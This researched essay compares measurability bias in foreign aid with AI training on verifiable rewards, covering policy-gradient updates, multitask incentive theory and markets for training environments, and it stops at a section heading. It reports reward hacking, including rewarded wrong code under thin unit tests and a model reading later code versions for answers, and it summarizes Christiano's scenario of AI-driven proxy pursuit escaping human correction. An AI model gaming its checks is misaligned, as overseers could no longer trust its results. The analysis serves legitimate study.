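# What human measurability bias predicts for AI trained on verifiable rewards

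## Two cases of rewarding what can be checked

Measurability bias is the tendency to favour goals and activities whose results are easy to measure over others that may matter as much or more. People have long debated this bias in foreign aid. From the 1990s, aid agencies and philanthropists moved towards programmes whose results they could count or test, and critics replied that this shift neglected valuable work with no countable result.

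Much of today's AI training also favors what can be checked. AI developers often give a model a "verifiable reward" when an automatic check finds its answer correct, for example when a program passes its tests or a number matches the answer key. Several AI researchers expect models to become very strong wherever checking is easy and to stay weaker elsewhere, and at least one expects whole institutions to favor what is easy to check. The aid episode looks like a precedent for these forecasts, but whether it is a good one depends on how each case works.

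### The push for measurable aid

In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, Andrew Natsios (2010) traces the American emphasis on measurement to Robert McNamara, who left the Ford Motor Company to run the Defense Department and in 1965 applied a budgeting system there that focused on measured outputs. In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) wrote its own version, a template that required every project document to list activities, outputs, purposes and goals. Within a few years 35 other Western government aid agencies had copied it. The larger change came with the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which required federal agencies to set objectives, collect data on them and report the results, and tied budgets to performance.

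USAID did more than the law required. The State Department wanted to absorb the agency, and Brian Atwood, who led USAID at the time, thought countable results would help save it. By fiscal year 1996, its country missions were reporting annually on a set of indicators. Researchers at George Mason University later ranked USAID first among 24 federal agencies for quality of compliance, while a former budget official told Natsios that the agency had taken "a double or triple dose".

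Economists were meanwhile bringing the randomized trial into development work. They offered a programme to randomly chosen villages or schools and compared them with the rest. In 2003 three economists founded the research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology now known as J-PAL to run such trials, and in 2019 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer won the Nobel prize in economics for the approach. Charity evaluators then used the same standard to advise private donors. GiveWell, which two former hedge-fund analysts started in 2007, recommends a short list of charities with strong evidence behind them. The list has long included groups that hand out bed nets and malaria medicine.

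Natsios, who ran USAID from 2001 to 2006, thinks the official side of this movement went badly wrong. He sorts the agency's work into three kinds. Service delivery means handing out food after a disaster, immunizing children, or building schools and roads. Institution building means training staff and setting up the systems and habits that let a ministry, a firm or a charity run itself. Policy reform means long conversations with ministers, legislators and business leaders about changing the rules. Service delivery produces results anyone can see and count, and those results depend mostly on things the agency and its contractors control. Institution building and policy reform take years and need the consent of local people in power.

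His central claim is that "those programs that are most transformational are the least measurable". By transformational he means, roughly, that the programme leaves behind a state, an economy and a civil society able to manage after the money stops. He argues that officials put their effort into programmes they could measure because auditors and Congress demanded numbers.

His budget figures fit the claim. Health took about 6 percent of American foreign aid in fiscal 1995 and nearly 30 percent in 2008. Rule of law and good governance, which Natsios says development theory almost universally ranks as the most important factors in development, got 8 percent in 2009, or 4 percent excluding Afghanistan and Iraq. He also describes a fight over schools in Afghanistan, where the Defense Department wanted to count school buildings and USAID wanted to count pupils, female pupils, textbooks, and trained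 teachers who were turning up for work. The military built its schools quickly, but the education ministry often did not staff them. The buildings were a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the thing wanted, and the number built was no longer a reliable guide to schooling. Natsios adds that USAID's measures were proxies too, since none of them showed whether the children learned anything.

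None of this establishes how large the bias was. Natsios offers cases and budget shares, and he writes as a former head of the agency he is defending. He also gives another explanation for the rise of health aid, which is that no lobby in donor countries opposes it, whereas farm aid meets opposition from farmers and environmental groups, and governance programmes threaten elites abroad. The years he compares also include 2003, when the United States launched its large HIV/AIDS programme in response to an epidemic. Measurability may have helped health programmes win funding, but we can't tell from his figures how much.

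Defenders of the results movement credit it with real gains and think the critics overstate the harm. Some of their evidence comes from Natsios's own essay. He reports that President Bush's malaria programme substantially reduced the disease in the countries it covered. Atwood told him that performance measurement helped managers see what did and did not work, but complained that by the second year inspectors had twisted it into a means of shutting down anything slow. Some work that is hard to measure can still be measured. A chain of Afghan health clinics, one of Natsios's favourite examples of institution building, had a measurable result by 2008, a 26 percent fall in under-five mortality. His staff had warned him in 2001 that such a result would take at least six or seven years. A study of USAID's democracy programmes between 1985 and 2005 found a significant positive effect on standard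 democracy indices, but it needed two decades of data from many countries, and some of the effect appeared only after funding had ended.

So the work that suffered had results that came too late for the annual report or showed up only in aggregate. Similar properties make a task hard to use in AI training.

### How a model learns from a check

In pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of mostly human-written text. Pretraining doesn't measure how well a task is done. The model picks up good and bad code alike, along with poetry, legal argument and gossip, because all of them are in the text.

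Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For some years the score came mostly from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A verifiable reward replaces that second model with a fixed check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual fields where this is possible: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. These are checkable domains, fields in which success can be judged quickly, with few resources and little dispute. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews the field every year, says the shift began with OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 and that nearly every other major lab has followed.

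In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on a public set of short Python exercises. One exercise might ask for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list.

The model writes eight attempts, which differ because a setting called temperature adds randomness. A program then runs each attempt against the exercise's unit tests, small checks such as "given 4, 9 and 2, the function should return 4". Zhang's exercises come with about three tests each. An attempt that passes them all earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, without anyone reading the code.

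Next the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI coding, credits this step with removing the need to train a separate network just to estimate how good an attempt is. In the version that *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes, also with groups of eight, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

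$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

If five of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each passing attempt then gets a score of about +0.77 and each failing one about −1.29. If only one attempt passes, it gets +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the exercise that round. The model learns only from problems it sometimes solves, which is one reason developers need so many of them.

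Last comes the weight update. The model built each attempt out of tokens (fragments of words or code) and gave each token a probability when it chose it. The algorithm works out, for every weight, which small change would have made the whole attempt more probable, multiplies that change by the attempt's score, and adds up the results:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

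Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the exercise, $y_i$ for an attempt and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model gives that attempt. The update changes the weights to make passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely, and a cap limits the size of each step. Developers can also add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, though both experiments left it out. The loop then repeats with another exercise. Zhang ran 400 steps on 250 exercises, and the run in *Rate or Fate?* took 1,410 steps on 10,239 exercises.

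The update is based on the tests rather than the purpose of the exercise, and tests can miss mistakes. One easy solution sorts the list and returns the second number from the end. Given 5, 5 and 3, it returns 5, which is wrong if the exercise is meant to find the second-largest distinct value. If none of the three tests contains a repeated number, this wrong program earns full reward every time the model writes it.

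Zhang measured how often this happens by training one set of models on the original tests and another on roughly a hundred automatically generated extra tests per exercise. Among 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests, about 48 percent, after weighting, were wrong code; in the others, no verified error in the code explained the failure. The weak original tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points but did almost no harm to skill, as the two groups ended 0.2 points apart on new exercises. Zhang claims this only for small models and short runs.

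### Forecasts from inside the field

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), starts from the observation that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to verify. Other tasks run the other way. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, and finding out whether it is good for people would take years. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei, an AI researcher, breaks verifiability into five properties:

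1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The check tracks real quality closely, with little noise.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting right from wrong.

The Python exercise has the first three properties on the list. It has the fourth to the extent that its tests are thorough, and the fifth only when results are averaged over many attempts, since a single attempt either passes or fails. Immunizing children in a district also does fairly well, though no one can do it a thousand times in parallel. Reforming a ministry lacks nearly all of the properties.

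Wei argues that when all five properties hold, training can take a great many steps and each step carries a lot of information. His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He points out that most AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability) are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them, but he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, popular benchmarks include almost no hard-to-check work, meaning work whose quality is slow, expensive or contested to judge. They therefore cannot show that models do worse at such work, which would look neglected in the scores even if models were quite good at it.

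Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also worked on Tesla's self-driving system, reaches a similar view with a shorter list of conditions in *Verifiability* (2025). For a model to practise a task, he argues, the environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. The last two conditions overlap heavily with Wei's list, but the first adds a requirement. A country, for example, cannot rerun a constitutional convention with a different draft to see which does better.

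Where these conditions fail, Karpathy says, ability has to come from imitation, which he considers weaker, or from what he calls the "neural net magic of generalization". He expects models to improve quickly at mathematics and code, possibly surpassing the best experts, and more slowly at creative and strategic work and at tasks that need context and common sense. But generalization may keep the gap between checkable and hard-to-check work small, for example if practice on code also improves a model's legal reasoning.

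Karpathy has since added a second factor. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) explains the uneven pattern of ability by some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". His example is chess, where OpenAI's models improved a lot between two generations. He attributes the improvement to a large amount of chess data in pretraining, though some people took it for general progress. Coding is both easy to check and very valuable commercially, so a model's strength in coding does not by itself show which of the two produced it. Natsios's budget shares are hard to interpret for the same reason.

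Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a broader forecast in *What failure looks like* in 2019, years before verifiable rewards became standard. He contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Trial and error works for persuasion because each attempt has a quick, visible outcome. Helping Bob judge well has no such outcome, and it requires understanding why a given kind of help would be good for him. Christiano draws the same contrast in other pairs, including reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live well.

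Christiano writes that easy-to-measure goals are already easier to pursue, and that machine learning will widen the gap because it can search through so many strategies. It will also "amplify existing institutional and social dynamics that already favor easily-measured goals". Companies, police forces and legislatures would get better at pursuing proxies until the proxies no longer matched what people wanted. For a while people could notice the problems and fix the measures, but later the system would become too complex for unaided human reasoning to correct. The essay contains no data, and Christiano presents it as a picture of how things might go. It is still the most direct statement of the idea that the AI problem is a continuation of Natsios's problem, with machine learning strengthening the same bias.

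### Three claims, and what a precedent can show

The forecast that AI will repeat the aid story bundles together three claims:

1. AI competence concentrates in checkable domains.
2. Influence follows competence, so that money, attention and decisions move towards the fields where AI is strong.
3. Hard-to-check goals lose out as a result.

Any of these can fail while the one before it holds. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but chess did not gain much power over anything else. Cheap, excellent code could also leave organizations with more money and staff for work that no test can score. "Losing out" can mean either doing worse relative to other goals or doing worse than before. As health's share of American aid grew, the other sectors' combined share shrank, but Natsios also says that USAID's spending more than doubled after 2001, so those sectors together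 may well have received more money than before.

A precedent supports a prediction only if the same mechanism is at work in both cases. Different causes can produce similar results, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Several mechanisms were at work in the aid case. Congress and donors chose which sectors to fund. Officials with limited hours spent them on whatever the auditors would examine. Managers accepted school buildings in place of schooling. Some staff saw that the measure was misleading, but whether they could act on that knowledge depended on how much discretion they had, a question the political scientist Dan Honig later studied across aid projects.

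Some of these have an obvious counterpart in AI. A developer with a limited budget has to choose which tasks to build training environments for, much as a donor chooses sectors. Others carry over less easily. Rewarding an aid officer for compliance reports takes time away from meetings with the health minister. But a model doesn't have limited working hours to divide among tasks, and a weight update that rewards better code may leave its other abilities alone, damage them, or improve them.

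## How funders and AI developers choose what to work on

Measurability bias can act before anyone earns a reward, because the need for evidence influences which problems funders and AI developers choose. If a donor never funds court reform, no auditor ever gives it a poor rating. Likewise, if a developer leaves a task out of a model's training, reinforcement learning never trains that skill directly.

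### Why testable programmes attract funders

An aid agency under pressure to show results has to show that it caused them. Suppose farmers in a district earn more after a training scheme. A good harvest could explain the rise, so the agency needs an estimate of what the farmers would have earned without the scheme. Impact evaluations estimate this by comparing people who received a programme, often chosen by lottery, with similar people who did not.

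A randomized trial requires many separate people, villages or schools, a treatment that researchers can give to some and withhold from others, and an outcome that appears before the study's money runs out. Trials of bed nets meet these conditions easily. But a country has only one constitution, one central bank and one supreme court, so researchers cannot reform any of them for a random half of its citizens.

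*Improving Development Aid Design and Evaluation* (Kleinfeld, 2015) describes two further obstacles to evaluating political reform. First, opponents fight back, so reforms advance, stall and reverse, and the result of an evaluation depends on when it is done. If a foundation that funded American gay rights groups had evaluated them in 2006, it would have found same-sex marriage legal only in Massachusetts, while 24 states had passed constitutional bans in the previous two years. By 2014 more than half the states had legalized it in some form. Yet most evaluations of development projects, when they happen at all, take place within about a year of the project's end. Second, the parts of a political system keep changing one another. In Colombia, for example, the government fought drug cartels and guerrillas while often cooperating with both. A study that changes one factor and holds the rest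 constant can show little about such a system.

Kleinfeld also argues that what funders decide to measure can determine what they do. Her examples make this plausible, but knowing how much it happened requires figures on studies and spending.

### Where the studies are and where the money goes

The first broad count of impact evaluations comes from *The growth of impact evaluation for international development* (Cameron, Mishra and Brown, 2015). A search of 45 databases, websites and libraries found 2,259 evaluations published in English between 1981 and 2012. About 65 percent dealt with health, nutrition or population, 23 percent with education, 15 percent with social protection (cash transfers, for example) and 10 percent with agriculture, with some studies counted in more than one sector. Only 0.6 percent dealt with energy and 0.4 percent, or nine studies, with transport. Researchers had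 used randomized trials in 83 percent of the health studies and in none of the 16 on economic policy.

Some of this skew reflects habit. Medical researchers were running trials long before aid agencies took much interest in them, and health journals published 107 of the 132 studies that appeared before 2000. Health already had the trained people and journals, so it would lead even if other sectors were just as easy to test.

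That count comes from a database run by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), a non-profit organization. The database has grown from the 4,205 studies that Sabet and Brown (2018) counted up to September 2015, in *Is impact evaluation still on the rise?*, to more than 22,500 on 3ie's current dashboard. Health was still the most studied sector among the 322 studies added in the first three months of 2025 (3ie, 2025).

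A count of studies is not a count of dollars, though. 3ie has also set each sector's share of aid beside its share of evaluations:

| Sector | Share of aid, 2008–2017 (%) | Share of impact evaluations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Government and civil society | 16.2 | 4.5 |
| Education | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| Transport and storage | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| Population and reproductive health | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Energy | 8.5 | 1.4 |
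| Health | 7.1 | 25.3 |
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Water and sanitation | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Social protection and similar services | 3.5 | 15.0 |
| Industry | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Banking and finance | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Communications | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Government, transport and energy together received 35 percent of the aid and 7 percent of the evaluations. The two health categories received 17 percent of the aid and 45 percent of the evaluations. If testability had influenced budgets as strongly as it influenced researchers, the shares of aid and evaluations would be much more similar. Donors kept paying for roads and power lines that nobody had tested with a control group, partly because they are expensive and countries want them.

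These are averages over a decade, so they can't show whether budgets were shifting towards testable sectors. The best evidence of a shift is the growth of health in Natsios's American figures. Health's share there was nearly 30 percent in 2008, well above the 17 percent in the table. This is what one would expect if the country with the heaviest reporting rules had the strongest bias, but the HIV programme makes that comparison hard to interpret too.

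Most official programmes never faced a trial either. Fewer than 10 percent of the evaluations that major agencies conducted directly were impact evaluations, according to the Center for Global Development's 2016 post *Improving Development Policy through Impact Evaluations*, and at USAID the figure for 2009 to 2012 was 3 percent. The pressure Natsios describes came mostly from simpler tools, such as annual indicators and audits. Charity evaluators like GiveWell, by contrast, deliberately favour programmes that can be tested. The Center's post also gives the best defence of this approach, a suggestion by Rachel Glennerster, then the head of J-PAL, that the benefits from evidence in just a few areas were large enough to justify the spending on all the impact evaluations. For example, evaluations found that charging even a small fee for preventive health products like bed nets has a big effect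 on demand.

The preference for testable things is easier to see inside a single sector. *Impact Evaluation of Energy Interventions*, a review of 85 studies, reports that researchers concentrated on rural electrification and improved cookstoves, while most investment went into generating and transmitting power. Researchers can compare households that have a new stove with households that don't, but they can't make that kind of comparison for a national grid. So even if energy counts as a studied sector, there is little evidence about most of what energy money buys.

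The amount of evidence depends on place as well as subject. Engelbert, Ravat and colleagues (2023), in *Half-time for SDG Evidence Generation*, looked at programmes outside health and found that evidence is often scarce from the countries with the most extreme problems, probably because rigorous studies are hard to run there. They also found only 26 evaluations of international partnerships, which are often one-off agreements with nothing to compare them to.

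How testable a sector looks depends a good deal on who has the data and who will fund studies. The same researchers report that studies on clean energy, economic growth and climate policy multiplied within four or five years, almost entirely because researchers in China, funded by Chinese government agencies, began evaluating Chinese policies. They mostly used existing datasets and methods that compare groups without random assignment. *Breakthrough to Policy Use* (Kaufman, Glassman and colleagues, 2022) also describes evaluators moving into deforestation and women's empowerment, which had received little attention before. Randomized trials made up about two-thirds of the studies up to 2012 but somewhat less than half of the current collection.

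### Buying and building tasks to practise on

AI developers depend on measurement more than donors do. An agency can fund a project it can't measure and still report optimistically on it, but reinforcement learning can't start without a score. For every task, the developer needs an environment for the model to act in, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code, and a grader that scores the attempt.

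Barber and Denain, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, gathered information on this market from 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them. In one of their examples, the model gets a raw dataset in an imitation of Excel and must build a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. In another, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb. Developers build some of these copies themselves and buy others from specialized startups or from the contractors who used to sell them human-labelled data. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, says the labs have outsourced much of the slow work of copying websites.

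Several interviewees agreed that single tasks cost roughly $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 for a rare, complex software task, so these prices are fairly well established. One interviewee mentioned figures around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

Estimates of total spending are less certain. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but this doesn't show that it spent that much. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by a venture capital firm, put Anthropic's annual spending in the tens of millions and projected three- to fivefold growth into 2026, which would still be less than half a billion dollars. As an investor, Wing would like this market to grow, so its estimate is not neutral.

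Even the larger figure, a billion dollars a year, is small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and a billion dollars is about a fortieth of that annual rate. This weakens the comparison with a donor dividing a fixed budget among sectors, because a developer that wanted environments for legal or medical judgement could afford many of them.

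AI developers have trouble buying graders they can trust. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking (scoring well on the check without doing what the check was meant to test) as the most important quality of a task. One lab researcher complained that models found the answer by looking at later versions of the same code. Making a grader robust takes many rounds of repair, and supervising the people who write the tasks is harder than finding them. Mechanize, a startup in this market, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, which is more than most tasks cost to make. A cheap task with a bad grader therefore wastes the computing as well as the price of the task, so a careful developer will prefer work where grading is already reliable.

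No developer publishes the split of its training tasks by domain, so the only evidence comes from interviews. Interviewees said that code and mathematics came first and remain the most plentiful, that mathematics may be shrinking, and that the fast growth is in "enterprise workflows", routine office work such as filing an expense report or updating a customer record. One founder said that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". The founder was predicting a boom in a product that startups like theirs sell, so the direction of growth is more believable than the size. The number of tasks is also a poor guide to training effort, just as the number of studies is a poor guide to research spending, because a developer can run one set of tasks for far longer than another.

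Coding has a version of the cookstove problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs pass the same unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs, and the tests don't distinguish them. A developer can train a model heavily on "coding" and still give it little practice in software design.

Developers also choose training tasks by difficulty. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so several interviewees wanted an initial success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. One said a developer might replace a task with a harder one when the success rate reaches around 70 percent. Choosing by difficulty excludes some tasks that are easy to check. The closest equivalent among donors is an agency that avoids the most fragile countries.

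Developers can still train models on a subject that lacks a reliable grader. They can train a model to imitate good examples, which Barber and Denain note is more practical when good examples are easy to produce and reliable graders are not. Models can also grade work against a rubric. Training tasks can double as benchmarks, though an employee of one startup estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by 10 to 20 times. Environment builders also turn well-known benchmarks into training tasks, so a subject without a popular benchmark lacks that source of tasks.

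### Are developers just following the money?

Coding is both easy to check and lucrative, so we can't tell from coding alone which of the two attracts developers. They may also choose it because the internet is full of code to train on and because they can judge programs themselves. To separate these explanations, we need to look at domains that have some of these features but not others.

Pure mathematics is easy to check, at least when a problem has a definite answer, but few customers pay for it. If developers simply followed revenue, they would have had little reason to start there. Yet OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Mathematics was also the cheapest place to begin, because it needs no elaborate environment. Developers may have relied on it less since then, which would fit the commercial explanation better, as one founder said that mathematics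 tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Developers may also have valued mathematics from the start as practice in reasoning, which would make it a commercial investment. The case slightly supports the view that developers choose work because it is easy to check, mostly as an account of where they began.

An easy check seems to make it possible for developers to work on a domain without making them want to. Any laptop can score a chess game instantly and without dispute, for example, but board games aren't among the growth areas in Barber and Denain's account, and Karpathy attributes the chess gains of OpenAI's models to pretraining data. DeepMind did work on Go for years, and its program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. There was no market for Go moves, so DeepMind's benefit was scientific and reputational.

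Companies pay a great deal for management and strategy, but the quality of that work is hard to check. If money alone determined what developers worked on, they would be putting a lot of effort into both. A decision to enter a new market may take years to prove right, luck affects the result, and nobody can go back and test the other choice. Interviewees instead described growth in expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records, the part of office work that produces something to check. This is the best evidence that checkability matters in addition to money, because the customers are often the same companies.

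The evidence from people who sell graded tasks isn't strong. They are poorly placed to describe skills that developers train in other ways, and their list of office tasks includes making slides from a brief, which has no single right answer. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on its own real work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Work that an employer cares about is evidently harder than the index suggests, but this result alone doesn't show whether the reason is that the work is hard to check.

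The two explanations also work together. A developer deciding what to train on will weigh a skill's value against the cost of teaching it, and a reliable check lowers that cost. If the skill is valuable enough, building a check is worth the expense, which is presumably why someone would spend $300,000 on a copy of Slack. If this is right, developers should eventually build graders for profitable work that is hard to check, but may never build them for unprofitable work.

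Data is a third candidate, and it leads to the more basic objection to Christiano's forecast that ease of measurement may not be what separates the things AI does well from those it does badly. Machine learning has other limits, and a sceptic could base an equally gloomy forecast on any of them. For example, statisticians measure a country's GDP every year without much trouble, but the record has a few hundred entries at most, far too few to train a large model. AI might therefore help microeconomics, which has data on millions of transactions, much more than macroeconomics, for reasons that have little to do with measurability.

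The objection works against "easy to measure" in the loose sense, but it has less force against the narrower idea of a checkable domain. Wei and Karpathy both require that a model can make many attempts, and nobody can make many attempts at a national economy. Part of what looks like a shortage of data is a lack of a repeatable check. Where a check exists, the model makes its own data by trying again, as a Go program does when it plays itself. Data also matters apart from any check. Pretraining gives a model a fluent prose style without a check, because so much prose exists. Similarly, in aid, existing records let the Chinese policy studies cover subjects that field trials had barely touched.

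A second part of the objection is that, historically, people have tended to try a new method on everything and then stop where it fails. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to problems with linear constraints, and he later tried it on his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up. Dantzig could tell that the method was failing because its answers were absurd. When a funder or a developer passes over a problem, there is no absurd answer to notice, because nobody ran the programme or trained the skill.

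Work that is hard to check and has no paying customer is the most likely to be neglected. Examples include Christiano's case of helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, and many of the governance programmes that Natsios defended. Difficulty of checking and lack of revenue would both lead developers to neglect such work, so knowing which explanation is right would not help it. The two explanations make different predictions about hard-to-check work that has paying customers. A company can cancel its subscription if a model's strategic advice is useless, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. In aid, by contrast, the villagers who receive a programme don't pay for it, so they can't put the same pressure on its funders.

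## What a checkable reward does to a person and to a model

After a donor has chosen its programmes, or a developer its training tasks, the reward also changes how the work is done. Economists have had a standard model of this effect on people since 1991. It explains why a worker with two tasks and a bonus for only one may neglect the other, and it is the closest thing to a theory behind Natsios's complaints. Some AI researchers now apply the same model to AI training, but the equations for a weight update predict a milder effect.

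### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a debate over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought they would stop teaching whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. Earlier economic models could not represent this debate because they gave the worker only one task.

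Holmstrom and Milgrom let the worker divide effort between several. In the teacher's case there are two, and the school can measure only one of them:

$$w = b + \alpha x, \qquad x = t_1 + \varepsilon$$

Here $w$ is the teacher's pay, $b$ is a fixed salary, $x$ is the test result and $\alpha$ is the bonus for each extra point. The test result depends on the teacher's effort on basic skills, $t_1$, plus luck and measurement error, $\varepsilon$. Effort on higher-order thinking, $t_2$, is not in the pay formula. Both kinds of effort tire the teacher and take up leisure time, and $C(t_1, t_2)$ measures this burden.

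The teacher adds effort to each task until the next bit costs as much as it earns. For basic skills that means a cost of $\alpha$, and for thinking skills a cost of zero. Working out how $t_2$ responds when the school raises the bonus gives

$$\frac{\partial t_2}{\partial \alpha} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}$$

The subscripts mark second derivatives. The denominator is always positive because the model assumes that each extra hour of effort is more tiring than the last. The direction of the change therefore depends on $C_{12}$, which measures how much more tiring an extra hour on one task makes an extra hour on the other. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, $C_{12}$ is positive and a bigger bonus reduces effort on the unmeasured task. If they help each other, for example because pupils who know grammar are easier to teach essay writing, $C_{12}$ is negative and a bigger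 bonus increases effort on both.

A checkable reward shifts effort most when a worker doesn't mind which task they do. Suppose a teacher on a flat salary is content to work 40 hours, however they are split. The head can ask for 25 hours on drilling basic skills and 15 on discussion. Any bonus for test scores, however small, makes an hour of drill worth more to the teacher than an hour of discussion, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on drill. Real teachers care which task they do, so the shift should be partial. Economists have run trials of teacher bonuses to test this.

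### Why flat pay can be the best pay

This extreme case leads to the paper's best-known result, that the employer may do best to offer no bonus at all, even for work it can measure perfectly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily tell whether the builder finishes on time. Courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are much harder to write into a contract, but a job without any of them is worth nothing to the owner. A bonus for punctuality draws all the builder's attention to punctuality, so the owner ends up with a worthless job. Under a flat fee, the builder is willing to divide the time as the owner asks. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, which in older models was the main reason for avoiding bonuses. It would also explain why late-completion clauses were common in commercial construction, where buyers could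 specify and monitor quality, but rare in home remodelling.

Less extreme cases have an intermediate answer. When thinking skills can't be measured at all, the best bonus for basic skills is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the school, $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of luck in the test. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much unmeasured work an extra hour of measured work pushes out. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 and pushes out half an hour of other teaching. If a full hour of that other teaching is worth 12, the top of the fraction is 10 − 6 = 4, and a modest bonus makes sense. If it is worth 20, the top is 10 − 10 = 0, so the best bonus is zero. A more reliable test shrinks the bottom of the fraction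 but leaves the top unchanged, so measuring basic skills more accurately can't fix this problem.

Flat pay only works because people do some work without being rewarded for it. Economists had usually assumed that a worker with no incentive does nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this assumption didn't affect the best contract when the worker had one task, but it matters a great deal when there are two. They assume instead that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit and need incentives only to go beyond it. A salaried teacher works up to that limit, so the school loses the extra hours a bonus would have produced but keeps the discussion classes.

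Holmstrom and Milgrom find the pattern in other trades too. Fast-food chains owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus, although the restaurants were otherwise much the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a strong sales bonus would lead managers to let the restaurant's long-term value run down, because they don't own it. These facts fit the model, but Holmstrom and Milgrom chose them to illustrate it, and other theories of the firm could probably explain some of them.

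USAID staff were salaried and earned no commission on immunizations, but the model only requires that the worker want something that rises with the measure, and a mission's budget would qualify. Writing reports leaves an officer less time to meet with the health minister, so $C_{12}$ is positive.

### What the update does with a quality nobody scores

Nothing in the training of a language model corresponds to the teacher's 40 hours. A model gives a probability to every answer it could write, and training tries to raise the average reward of those answers:

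$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the exercise and $y$ for an answer, and $R(y)$ is the reward. To improve $J$, the algorithm needs to know how it changes with the weights. That slope is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

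The second step uses the fact that the slope of a quantity's logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by its value. This replaces a sum over every possible answer, which no computer could finish, with an average over answers the model writes. The earlier update on Python exercises estimated this average from eight attempts.

The reward $R$ enters the formula only as a number that multiplies each answer's gradient. Let $m$ be the quality that the check measures, such as whether a program passes its tests, and let $u$ be a quality it ignores, such as whether another programmer could read the code. If $R$ depends only on $m$, then $u$ doesn't appear in the formula and gets no direct signal.

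Readability can still be rewarded indirectly. In the earlier group of eight attempts, five passed and scored about +0.77 each, and three failed and scored about −1.29 each. Suppose four of the eight programs are readable and four are tangled. If three of the readable programs passed and only two of the tangled ones did, the readable group's scores add up to +1.03 and the tangled group's to −1.03. The update then makes readable code more likely, although nobody graded readability. If the pass counts were reversed, it would make tangled code more likely. If three in each group had passed, both sums would be zero. In a single batch, a difference like this may be luck, but over thousands of batches the luck averages out, leaving the effect of any tendency for readable code to pass more or less often than tangled code.

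### How far training moves things

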